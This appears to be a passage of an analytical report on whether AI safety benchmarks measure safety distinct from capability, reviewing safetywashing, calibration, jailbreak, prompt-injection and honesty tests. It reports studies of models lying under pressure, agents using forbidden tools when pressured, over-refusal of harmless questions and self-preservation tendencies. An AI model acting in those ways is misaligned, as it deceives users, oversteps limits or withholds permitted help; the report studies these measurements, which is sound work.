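The main table marks 13 of its 70 scores as estimates, including five capability scores. These estimates don't explain the narrow capability range, because the five models with reported capability scores span all of it. The safety range depends more on estimates. The main table marks only one of the 100-attempt scores as an estimate, but a separate table of sources classes eight of the ten as estimated. The two reported scores are 0.37 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.15 for DeepSeek V3.2, so the top of the range, Llama 4's 0.52, is an estimate.

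Ulurmak and Kurban acknowledge most of these limits. They warn that the scores come from different protocols, that they didn't choose the models at random, and that the pattern "does not establish a capability–safety relationship". With ten models, their confidence interval for the correlation between capability and 100-attempt robustness includes both negative and positive values.

They also advise against a single safety score, and recommend reporting capability, behaviour under attack and the developer's openness separately. Their own composite illustrates the problem, because it averages the four behavioural measures with ratings for transparency and auditability. A developer could therefore raise its model's safety score by publishing more documents, without changing the model's behaviour.

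### When the capability test changes

Capability scores can also rise from near the bottom of a scale to near the top within months. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% at launch in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The table adds scores from two of Epoch AI's newsletters, *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

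| Model | Version of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | Original | About 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | Corrected | About 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6% |

The jump from 38% to 75% reflects changes to the test as well as better models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that a June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. If all 19 had been impossible to get right, the highest possible score on the original 50 would have been 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would have been more than half of that maximum. Some of the errors were probably less serious. A notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* a month before the revision reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal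 errors in about a third of problems across all tiers.

GPT-6 Astra is now near the ceiling, with a score of 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems that Epoch AI uses to score models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98% and says that the model "saturates" the test. A better model could solve at most one more problem, a gain of 2.4 points. If its safety score rose by 5 points, a chart would show safety improving at least twice as fast as capability, even if the model had made large capability gains that the test could not measure.

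The usual response to saturation is a harder test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models tested solved none. The task is different from Tier 4, but both are reasonable tests of advanced mathematics. Any safety score between 3% and 97.6% would be higher than Astra's score on *FrontierMath Erdős* and lower than its score on Tier 4.

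Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions from many fields, have also risen but are not yet near 100%. The best score in the paper that introduced it in early 2025 was 8%, and Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 was allowed to use tools such as web search, which can raise scores. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 41.4% without tools and 52.2% with them, according to figures that R&D World (2026) compiled from developers' own reports.

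A safeguard can lower the ceiling on a capability test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam in independent testing but refused 9% of the questions. If the testers count refusals as failures, the model can't score above 91%. Its developer could then narrow the measured gap between capability and safety by making the model refuse more harmless exam questions, as long as its safety score stayed the same.

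Suppose an institute charts the best Tier 4 score each year beside a safety score that stays at 80%. In July 2025, the safety score is 75 points higher than the capability score. In September 2026, it is 18 points lower, and the institute warns of an imbalance. The institute then replaces Tier 4 with FrontierMath Erdős because Tier 4 is saturated. The safety score is now 77 points higher than the capability score, although no model has changed since the warning.

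## Whether safety scores rise with capability

A safety score may measure capability if models pass the safety items mainly by knowing more or reasoning better. P4, the premise that the safety score measures a single thing other than capability, would then be false. Both scores would come from capability tests, and the gap between them would mostly reflect which test was harder.

Researchers usually compare safety and capability scores by checking whether more capable models get higher safety scores. Ren and colleagues did the founding study to expose safetywashing, which means presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. For example, a developer could train a larger model, see its score rise on a "safety" benchmark that mostly tests knowledge, and advertise the result as progress on safety.

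### A single capability score for each model

To get one capability number per model, Ren and colleagues first ran 26 chat models, from a Qwen-1.5 model with half a billion parameters to Falcon 180B, on twelve capability benchmarks such as MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K. They then standardised each benchmark's results by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so a score of 1 meant one standard deviation above the average model.

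The next step was principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most across the models. This sum is the first principal component, and its value for a model is that model's capabilities score:

capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is a standardised score and each w is a weight, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. If the weights were all equal, a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score 3.46. The actual scores ran from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. The sum accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the twelve benchmarks because the benchmarks rank models similarly, with an average correlation of 0.675.

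Finally, they oriented each safety benchmark so that higher scores meant greater safety, and calculated Spearman's ρ between its scores and the capabilities scores. They call this the capabilities correlation and report it as a percentage, so their 82% means ρ = 0.82. For comparison, they note that scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests, have a correlation of 0.815. They treat correlations below 0.40 as low.

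They also repeated the calculation for the 21 chat models with available estimates of training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, using those estimates instead of the twelve capability tests. The results were similar for most benchmarks, so they don't depend much on which capability tests were chosen.

### Results by type of test

The table gives a selection of the correlations for chat models.

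| What earns a higher safety score | Benchmark | ρ with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Choosing the true answer over a common misconception | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving replies that people are likely to prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treating social groups alike | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Human-written templates | −0.31 |
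| | TAP, an automated attacker | −0.43 |
| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Getting questions on hazardous biology wrong | WMDP, biosecurity | −0.88 |

This evidence counts against P4 for the first three rows. ETHICS and the capabilities score rank models about as similarly as the SAT and ACT rank students.

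Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined track capability closely. That share depends on which benchmarks count as safety benchmarks. They included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (capability correlation 0.78), because its makers proposed it for experiments in supervising systems that outperform people. An evaluator who regards GPQA and MT-Bench as capability tests would leave them out and get a lower share.

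Whether a benchmark in the table tests knowledge or behaviour is not a reliable guide to whether its scores rise with capability. Ren and colleagues suggest something like this distinction for their ethics benchmarks, with scores rising on tests of knowledge but not on tests of behaviour, but they warn against relying on it without measuring. On TruthfulQA, for example, the correlation with capability was 0.81 when models chose from a list of answers, but 0.33 when they wrote their own and a judge checked only whether they were true. A model can do well on that second version without knowing much, because a reply such as "I have no comment" is never false. The correlation rose to 0.73 when written answers also had to be informative.

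BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, has two versions of its questions. Scores on the ambiguous version, where the text leaves the answer open, had a correlation of −0.37 with capability. The correlation was 0.77 for the other version, which is largely a reading test because the text supplies the answer. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting this second version as a safety metric for its Gemma models. Desai and colleagues also found that BBQ accuracy correlates more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests.

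### Accuracy inside a calibration score

Some safety metrics follow capability because of how they are calculated. When a well-calibrated model states 70% confidence, for example, it is right about 70% of the time. Calibration matters for safety because it helps users judge when to double-check an answer. A common metric is the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

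If c is the confidence and p(c) is the share of answers that are right at that confidence, the Brier score splits into two terms:

Brier score = average of (p(c) − c)² + average of p(c)(1 − p(c))

The first term is the calibration error, and its square root is the RMS (root mean square) calibration error. The second is the refinement term, which doesn't depend on whether the stated confidence is correct and is close to zero for a model that is nearly always right.

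Suppose model X is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence, and model Y is right 95% of the time and always states 99% confidence.

| | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Model Y | 0.002 | 0.048 | 0.049 |

X is perfectly calibrated, while Y is wrong five times as often as its stated confidence implies. Y still gets a much better Brier score because it answers more questions correctly. Ren and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. Across chat models answering MMLU questions, the oriented Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, compared with 0.201 for the RMS calibration error. The correlation for RMS calibration error was higher on two other datasets, at 0.48 and 0.39, but still far below 0.955.

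The refinement term depends on more than accuracy. Suppose another model is also right 60% of the time, but it gives half its answers with 95% confidence and half with 25%, and is right at exactly those rates. Its refinement term is 0.118, less than half of X's. Knowing which answers to doubt is useful for safety, and it improves the Brier score. The score is a problem for comparing models that differ greatly in accuracy, because those differences outweigh everything else. Ren and colleagues accept that the score may isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model.

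### Hazardous knowledge scored in reverse

WMDP's safety score is 1 − K, where K is the share of hazardous-knowledge questions a model gets right, so the score falls almost by construction as capability rises. The biosecurity score's correlation of −0.88 with capability therefore means that knowledge of hazardous biology correlates with capability at +0.88. That is higher than the 0.83 for MMLU, one of the benchmarks that make up the capabilities score.

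Ren and colleagues regard WMDP as unsuitable for safetywashing, since a developer can't raise this safety score by making a model generally more capable. That is right, but it doesn't defend P4, because a ranking with an almost perfect negative correlation with capability depends on capability as much as one with an almost perfect positive correlation.

The reversal also has an odd effect on the gap. If a model's capability score C happens to equal K, then

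gap = C − (1 − K) = 2C − 1

The gap is 0 for a model that scores 0.50 on both tests, 0.40 for one that scores 0.70 on both, and 0.80 for one that scores 0.90 on both. Each point of capability adds two points to the gap. A chart of successive models would therefore show a widening gap between capability and safety even if every model refused every dangerous request. An evaluator who wants to warn that models know more about pathogens can report K alone.

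Developers can break the link through unlearning, which is training that removes particular knowledge from a model. When unlearning lowers K, a would-be attacker can learn less from the model, and WMDP is a sensible way to measure that reduction.

### Weak models that look safe

Behavioural tests can reflect capability less visibly, because a model may avoid harm only by failing to do much of anything. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tests eight AI agents that operate phones. It measures separately whether an agent produces a relevant action at a risky moment and, when it does, whether that action is safe. Performance on ordinary phone tasks correlated at 0.906 with the first measure and only 0.239 with the second.

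Two agents with almost the same general ability differed widely in how often they chose safely. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.0% on ordinary tasks and chose safely in 88.0% of the cases where it produced a relevant action. Another agent scored 52.8% on ordinary tasks but chose safely in only 31.4% of such cases. With only eight agents, however, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.239 runs from about −0.56 to 0.81, so the data provide little evidence that the relationship is weak.

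If a benchmark counts every outcome without harm as safe, agents that cause no harm only because they lack the skill also score as safe. Scores could then fall as capability rises, even if the agents were making better choices.

Something similar may affect *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tries to separate honesty from accuracy. The researchers pressure a model to say something false, then ask it about the same fact several times without pressure to learn its belief. The model counts as lying if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and as inaccurate if its belief contradicts the facts. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (ρ = 0.873) while honesty fell (ρ = −0.599). This is good evidence that the honesty score does not just measure knowledge.

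The fall in honesty is harder to interpret. The honesty score is 1 minus the share of items on which the model lies, and the researchers don't count a lie when a model has no consistent belief. They also found that larger models have consistent beliefs more often, so a larger model can get a lower score even if it lies less often when it has a consistent belief. Suppose a small model has consistent beliefs on 50% of items and lies on 60% of those, while a large model has them on 90% and lies on 50% of those. The small model's honesty score is 70% and the large model's is 55%. Scoring each model only on the items where it has a consistent belief would avoid this problem.

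### Models, training and history

A correlation between safety and capability scores across models describes how developers have built models so far. Newer models tend to be more capable, and they have often also had more safety training. A safety benchmark could therefore correlate with capability without testing it, just because the same companies improved both safety and capability over the same period.

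Ren and colleagues provide some evidence on this because they also tested 27 base models, which haven't yet been trained as chat assistants.

| Benchmark | ρ for base models | ρ for chat models |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | 0.31 | −0.37 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | −0.79 | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | −0.66 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | −0.93 | −0.88 |

"Safetywashing" reports that its analysis generally doesn't change markedly when base models replace chat models. That seems fair for ETHICS, sycophancy and WMDP, but the jailbreak results do change. Among base models, the more capable ones complied with jailbreaks far more reliably, perhaps because the weakest couldn't produce a usable harmful answer. The link is much weaker among chat models, many of which had been trained to refuse. Both groups were tested on the same items, so the correlation with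 capability depends on the models' training as well as on the benchmark.

Training could change the correlation between safety and capability scores substantially. Suppose five models' ranking on WMDP's reversed score is the exact opposite of their ranking on capability, so ρ = −1. The developers of the most capable and second most capable models then use unlearning, and those models become the safest and second safest, respectively. The other three keep their relative order. The correlation is now 0.6, although the benchmark questions are the same. An evaluator could produce a similar change by choosing which models to include.

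Ren and colleagues recommend recalculating the correlations as developers adopt new training techniques. Doing so is reasonable if the goal is to find out which safety problems have been shrinking as models improve. But a correlation from 2024 can't establish whether a benchmark measures capability in models from late 2026.

### Small panels and narrow ranges

Many of these correlations come from few models. For a true correlation near 0.40 and 26 independent models, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.68, which covers both "low" and "high" on Ren and colleagues' scale. Their 26 models aren't independent, since eight belong to the Qwen-1.5 family. Smaller panels can be more misleading. *Safety, or Just Capability?* reports a correlation between two safety scores of −0.64 across seven models but +0.02 across eighteen.

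A relationship between two scores is also easier to see when the models differ widely in capability, and Ren and colleagues' largest chat model has 360 times as many parameters as their smallest. If two scores have a correlation of 0.80 and a straight-line relationship with even scatter, limiting the panel to models with half the spread in capability reduces the correlation to about 0.55. With a quarter of the spread, it falls to about 0.32. A company choosing between a few leading models might therefore find almost no relationship on a benchmark where the full panel showed a strong one. This also weakens the comparison with the SAT and the ACT, because the students who take both probably differ much less than these models do.

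*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) shows how pooling results across models and languages can create a correlation between capability and safety. It tested ten leading models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations of model and language, accuracy on a general-knowledge test had a correlation of −0.47 with the success rate of attacks, so combinations with higher accuracy tended to look safer. Subtracting each model's average and each language's average left a correlation of −0.03. When a model scored unusually well on the knowledge test in some language, it was no better than usual at resisting attacks in that language.

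The averages for individual languages also suggest that something besides knowledge affected how often attacks succeeded. Attacks succeeded 34.5% of the time in English and 48.3% in Spanish, although accuracy on the knowledge test differed by only 1.5 points. The researchers caution that they can't separate the effects of language from those of country.

### Later results

*PropensityBench* was designed to measure an AI agent's choices separately from its skill. The agent gets a task and two tools for completing it, one safe and one that the instructions forbid. The safe tool always returns an error. If the agent keeps trying, the researchers send up to twelve messages of increasing pressure, for instance about deadlines or money, and record whether it ever uses the forbidden tool. Both tools are easy to use, so a model can't get a good safety score by being incompetent.

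Under pressure, OpenAI's o3 used the forbidden tool in 10.5% of scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79.0%. Across the twelve models, safety had a Pearson correlation of about 0.10 with ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote between two models' replies. The paper concludes that capability is "largely decoupled" from safety. The study's design supports that conclusion better than the correlation does, because with twelve models the correlation's 95% interval runs from about −0.50 to 0.64.

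Evidence from 2026 is mixed. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, found that models better at following instructions were generally safer. It excluded runs in which the agent failed to execute the task, so weaker models didn't gain safety points from those failures. The trend was clearest among proprietary models, and *LPS-Bench* suggests that safety tuning is probably part of the reason. This again makes it hard to separate the effect of capability from that of training.

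*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found no general correlation between the size of open models and how often attacks on them succeeded, but larger models were less safe within the GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and distilled DeepSeek-R1 families. Differences between developers' safety training can hide such a trend when all the families are compared together. Size is also only a rough measure of capability, particularly across families.

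The relationship between sycophancy and capability may have reversed. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were more sycophantic, but *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) found that larger Qwen 3 models were less sycophantic on medical questions, in a range from 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters. Llama 3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters were more sycophantic than Qwen 3 models of similar size. The two studies used different questions, so the reversal could come from the tests or from how developers now train models. According to the newer study, small models also sometimes change their answers erratically, and a raw sycophancy score counts these changes as giving in to the user.

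In the most recent results, from *HEARSAYBENCH*, upgrades within the Claude and Gemini families barely changed the harm average. On this test at least, recent models aren't becoming much safer just by getting better at other things. None of these later studies repeats Ren and colleagues' full analysis, with a common capabilities score and dozens of safety benchmarks, on current models.

### Safety that comes with capability

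A safety score can correlate strongly with capability and still measure something besides capability. Among children, height correlates strongly with vocabulary because both increase with age, but measuring a child's height doesn't test their vocabulary. Training compute could similarly raise both safety and capability scores in models. Greater capability can also make users safer, as when an agent stops deleting the wrong files because it now understands the instructions.

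Ren and colleagues agree that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents, but they would rather researchers work on problems that aren't likely to shrink as models improve. They are arguing for differential progress, which means improving safety beyond what the accompanying change in capability would have brought. This argument doesn't require safety scores that correlate with capability to be false measures of safety.

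For P4, an experiment on a single model is more informative than a correlation across many. If researchers can change the safety score without changing the model's knowledge or skills, the score must depend on something besides these. In *The MASK Benchmark*, an instruction to be honest raised the honesty score of Llama-2-7B by 12.2%, and the instruction is unlikely to have made the model more knowledgeable. In *PropensityBench*, giving a forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name raised o4-mini's use of it from 15.8% to 59.3% of scenarios, although the tool's function and the warnings about it stayed the same.

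A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a safety test is good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Scoring every item by coin toss would produce scores unrelated to capability or safety. Noise in a real test also weakens the correlation, but less severely. If the true correlation is 0.80 but only a quarter of the variation in safety scores would repeat on a second run, the expected correlation is 0.80 × √0.25 = 0.40, even with a perfect measure of capability. An unreliable safety benchmark can therefore look more independent of capability than a reliable one.

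### Correlation and comparable levels

Even a perfect correlation between safety and capability scores wouldn't show that they share a unit. Ranking squares by side length gives the same order as ranking them by area, so ρ = 1, but a square's side length can't be greater or less than its area.

The same holds when both scores are percentages, as *PropensityBench* shows. It tested the same twelve models with two names for the forbidden tool. On average, the models avoided the tool in 53.1% of scenarios when its name sounded harmful and in 35.8% when it sounded harmless. The models ranked in almost the same order both times (ρ = 0.93). Compared with an average capability score of 45%, safety would seem to be ahead with the harmful-sounding name and behind with the harmless-sounding one.

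Levels can also be compared without a correlation. Monthly rainfall in two distant cities might have a correlation of zero, but we can still say that one city had 30 millimetres more than the other in May, because both measure rain in millimetres. If safety and capability shared a unit, we could likewise say that model A had less safety than capability, even if the two were uncorrelated across models.

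## Whether safety benchmarks measure one thing

P4, the premise that a safety score measures a single thing other than capability, can fail even if safety is separate from capability. "Safety" might refer to several properties that don't rise and fall together, and a model's safety score would then depend on which of them the benchmark tested. Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of personality and intelligence, and developed a way to check for it by comparing tests with each other.

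### Convergent and discriminant validity

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed two requirements for validating a test. A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with those of other tests of the same property, especially tests that use a different method. It has discriminant validity if its scores agree less with those of tests of other properties. For example, a bathroom scale should agree with a doctor's scale and agree less with a tape measure.

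Campbell and Fiske called every test a "trait-method unit", because a score reflects both the trait and the way the test measures it. To separate the two, researchers measure several traits by several methods and compare the correlations. One of Campbell and Fiske's examples is a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated their classmates. The ratings for courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the ratings for courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Perhaps the ratings mostly showed how much the children liked each other.

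A test can also fail by correlating too strongly with tests of something else. In a 1936 study, three parts of a test of social intelligence correlated with each other at only 0.23 to 0.31, but its comprehension part correlated at 0.48 with the comprehension part of an ordinary test of mental alertness. This was evidence against treating social intelligence as a separate ability.

### Agreement among tests with the same label

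Desai and colleagues adapted this approach to 56 AI benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety, using 53 models. They labelled each benchmark with a concept, such as reasoning, refusal or bias, and compared how the benchmarks rank the models. They left out four benchmarks that no longer separated the models well and four on which models lost points for the format of their answers.

On the remaining 48, the average rank correlation between tests with the same label was 0.29 higher for capability tests than for safety tests. Among tests of refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, many pairs with the same label had correlations near or below zero.

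Capability tests with different labels agreed about as well as those with the same label, so replacing a reasoning test with a knowledge test will usually give a similar ranking of models. But replacing one bias test with another may change the ranking a lot.

The pattern also holds for newer models. The table gives four of the results for all the models and for two groups split by release date.

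| Result | All 53 models | Before October 2024 | October 2024 onward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between same-label tests, capability minus safety | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Correlation of refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones | −0.42 | −0.51 | −0.30 |
| Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour: correlation with capability minus correlation with other safety concepts (signs ignored) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
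| BBQ accuracy: correlation with reasoning tests minus correlation with bias tests (signs ignored) | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The third row supports the finding that some safety tests track capability more closely than they track other safety tests, but the average difference of 0.04 is small. The evidence from individual items is stronger for ethics. Desai and colleagues hid a fifth of the pass-or-fail results for each pair of tests and predicted them twice, once with one trait value per model for both tests and once with a separate value for each test. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure.

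Using separate traits instead of a single trait raised AUC by an average of 0.012 for pairs of capability tests. The gain was also 0.012 for pairs of one ethics test and one capability test, so a single trait described these pairs about as well as it described two capability tests. The gain was 0.032 for safety tests with the same label. Even that is modest, probably because both methods also use the difficulty of each item, which accounts for much of their accuracy.

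A single benchmark can also mix two properties. Desai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions. With this scoring, a model can look safe because it knows little about weapons, or because it knows a lot and refuses to answer.

### Shared formats and the BBQ case

Tests can agree because they share a method, as may have happened with the classmates' ratings. Desai and colleagues looked for this among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They used a regression to predict how well two tests agree, based on whether the tests share a concept and whether they share a scoring format (multiple choice, exact match or a language-model judge). Sharing a format had a coefficient of 0.275, about twice the 0.138 for sharing a concept. When they grouped the formats into two, language-model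 judge and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

These coefficients may overstate the effect of format. Every test in this analysis with a language-model judge was a refusal test, and all but one of the refusal tests had such a judge, so the regression has little evidence to separate the effect of format from the effect of the concept being tested. The exception, the multiple-choice version of SGBench, is consistent with an effect of format, because it ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like other refusal tests.

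Bias tests provide clearer evidence. Gender and race scores from the same test agreed better than gender scores from two different tests, and the average correlations differed by 0.72. The reverse should be true if the tests measured gender bias and racial bias as such.

BBQ accuracy may be mislabeled as a measure of bias. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. This may explain why BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests (a difference of 0.15, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.23).

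It was the only bias benchmark OpenAI used for the release of GPT-5, and the only one Anthropic used for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anyone who charted those results as safety scores against capability scores would be comparing capability with something close to a reasoning test. But the same method doesn't class every safety test as a capability test. Scores on OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, agreed far better with scores on other over-refusal tests than with scores on tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

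### Three factors in eight benchmarks

Factor analysis estimates how many properties underlie a set of tests, which correlations between pairs of tests don't directly show. It looks for a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that could produce the whole pattern of correlations. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the IRT equation to estimate a trait value for each model on each of eight safety benchmarks, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results.

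A single factor explained 47% of the variation between models and fitted badly. Its error (RMSEA) was 0.32, whereas a close fit conventionally has an error below 0.06. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%. For comparison, Ren and colleagues' single capability score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in twelve capability tests, although they used different models and a slightly different method.

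Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use the three-factor solution but regard only "at least two" factors as a robust conclusion, because their criteria give conflicting results on the third. The table shows which benchmarks group together and how each group's replies are scored.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end | Language-model judges |
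| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | A similarity score and a trained classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | A search for set phrases |

Surprisingly, neither Do-Not-Answer nor AdvBench falls under refusal strictness, although both test whether models refuse harmful requests. The scoring methods may explain this, because they divide the benchmarks in the same way as the factors do, as the last column shows. Rescoring the AdvBench replies with a language-model judge would show whether AdvBench still belongs with Health-ORSC. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that their factor names summarise statistical patterns and aren't necessarily validated constructs.

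However, scoring methods can't easily explain the most important result, which is that models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the over-refusal test, all use language-model judges. Trait values on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89 with each other, but −0.67 to −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard.

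### Averaging two opposite faults

This trade-off makes an average hard to interpret. Suppose model A's safety score of 0.60 is the average of two tests, in which it refuses 50% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless requests that look harmful. If its developer makes it stricter, so that it refuses 70% of the harmful requests but answers only 50% of the harmless ones, its score is still 0.60.

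| Version of A | Refuses harmful requests | Answers harmless requests | Average of the two | Average with three refusal tests and one over-refusal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Stricter | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The plain average stays at 0.60, so the gap between A's safety score and its capability score of 0.90 stays at 0.30, although A's behaviour has changed a lot. If the evaluator uses three refusal tests that all give the same result, the gap shrinks from 0.35 to 0.25. But A is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, since both versions refuse harmful requests 20 percentage points more often than harmless ones.

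An evaluator could make the safety benchmarks correlate by reversing the over-refusal score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that reversing OR-Bench-Hard scores raised the average correlation among OR-Bench-Hard, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench from −0.18 to 0.78. Averaging the three scores then measures strictness well, but it doesn't measure safety, because refusing harmless requests raises the average.

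Reversing one test's scores doesn't remove every conflict either. AHB, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, had a correlation of −0.56 with TruthfulQA. Across all eight benchmarks, with no scores reversed, the average correlation was only 0.10.

### Three rankings of the same agents

Tests of AI agents also rank models differently. *Safety, or Just Capability?* compares the rankings of 18 models on three such tests. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and judges which were unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether a model resists prompt injections in its tools' output. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task the model completes. Each model in the table ranked first on one of the tests.

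| Model | R-Judge (share of harmless records it recognises) | InjecAgent (attacks resisted) | AgentHarm (1 minus harmful-task score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |

Llama-3.1-8B scored 30% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Its safety score was 59 points higher than that on AgentHarm, about the same on InjecAgent and 26 points lower on R-Judge.

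Two of those scores are doubtful for this model. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which may make a weak model look safer than it is. On InjecAgent, only 116 of the model's 300 replies were valid. Its score would be 0.12 if every invalid reply counted as a successful attack and 0.74 if every one counted as safe. But the choice of items probably doesn't explain the disagreement across the whole panel, because scores from random halves of each test correlated at 0.93 or higher.

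The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm was −0.64 with seven models and +0.02 once there were 18. The seven-model figure is weak evidence of a trade-off between recognising harmless records and avoiding harmful tasks, because a quarter of random seven-model subsets had correlations of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The 18-model figure is also uncertain, since leaving out one developer's models changes it to between −0.22 and 0.39, depending on the developer.

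The earlier paper *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* compared twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks and also found no evidence that the benchmarks' rankings agree. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.10.

Even a single test can rank models differently depending on the metric. R-Judge's headline metric, F1, combines precision, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

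F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A model that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 0.690. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although they distinguished between records. Balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of safe and unsafe records that a model judges correctly, would be only 0.50 for the model that always answers "unsafe".

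The metric also affects whether R-Judge looks like a capability test. F1 correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, the general-knowledge test, but the share of harmless records recognised as harmless correlated at only 0.16.

After adjusting for general knowledge, *Safety, or Just Capability?* found a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models between scores on AgentHarm, an agent-safety benchmark, and a separate jailbreak test. Both measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation is evidence that they measure a shared, narrower property, but not that either measures safety as a whole.

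### Evidence for a general factor

The best evidence that safety is one thing comes from *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026). Petrova and Burden tested 24 models in 904 conversations covering 37 behaviours, including honesty, resistance to manipulation and acceptance of human oversight. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on others. They compare this general factor to the one psychologists find in tests of human intelligence. The main exception was self-preservation, since models that scored higher on it tended to score lower on the general factor.

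This is a broader set of behaviours than Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested, so it deserves some weight. But one model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged every conversation on the same five-point scale. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, this is many traits measured by one method, as in the classmates' ratings. The judge's scores correlated with people's scores at 0.84 on a sample of 50 conversations, which is reassuring. However, the judge and the human raters rarely identified the same failings (F1 = 0.11), so an overall impression of each reply may have influenced the scores.

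The scale may also hide the trade-off between refusing and answering. A reply must be both appropriate and helpful to get full marks, so a model can't get full marks on every prompt by refusing everything. This is a sensible way to mark replies, but it combines refusing too often and answering too readily into one score before the factor analysis begins.

A general factor in safety scores, like a correlation between safety and capability, could come from differences between developers rather than from a single trait inside models. A company that invests heavily in safety training may improve honesty, refusals and resistance to manipulation separately, and scores on the three would then be correlated across companies.

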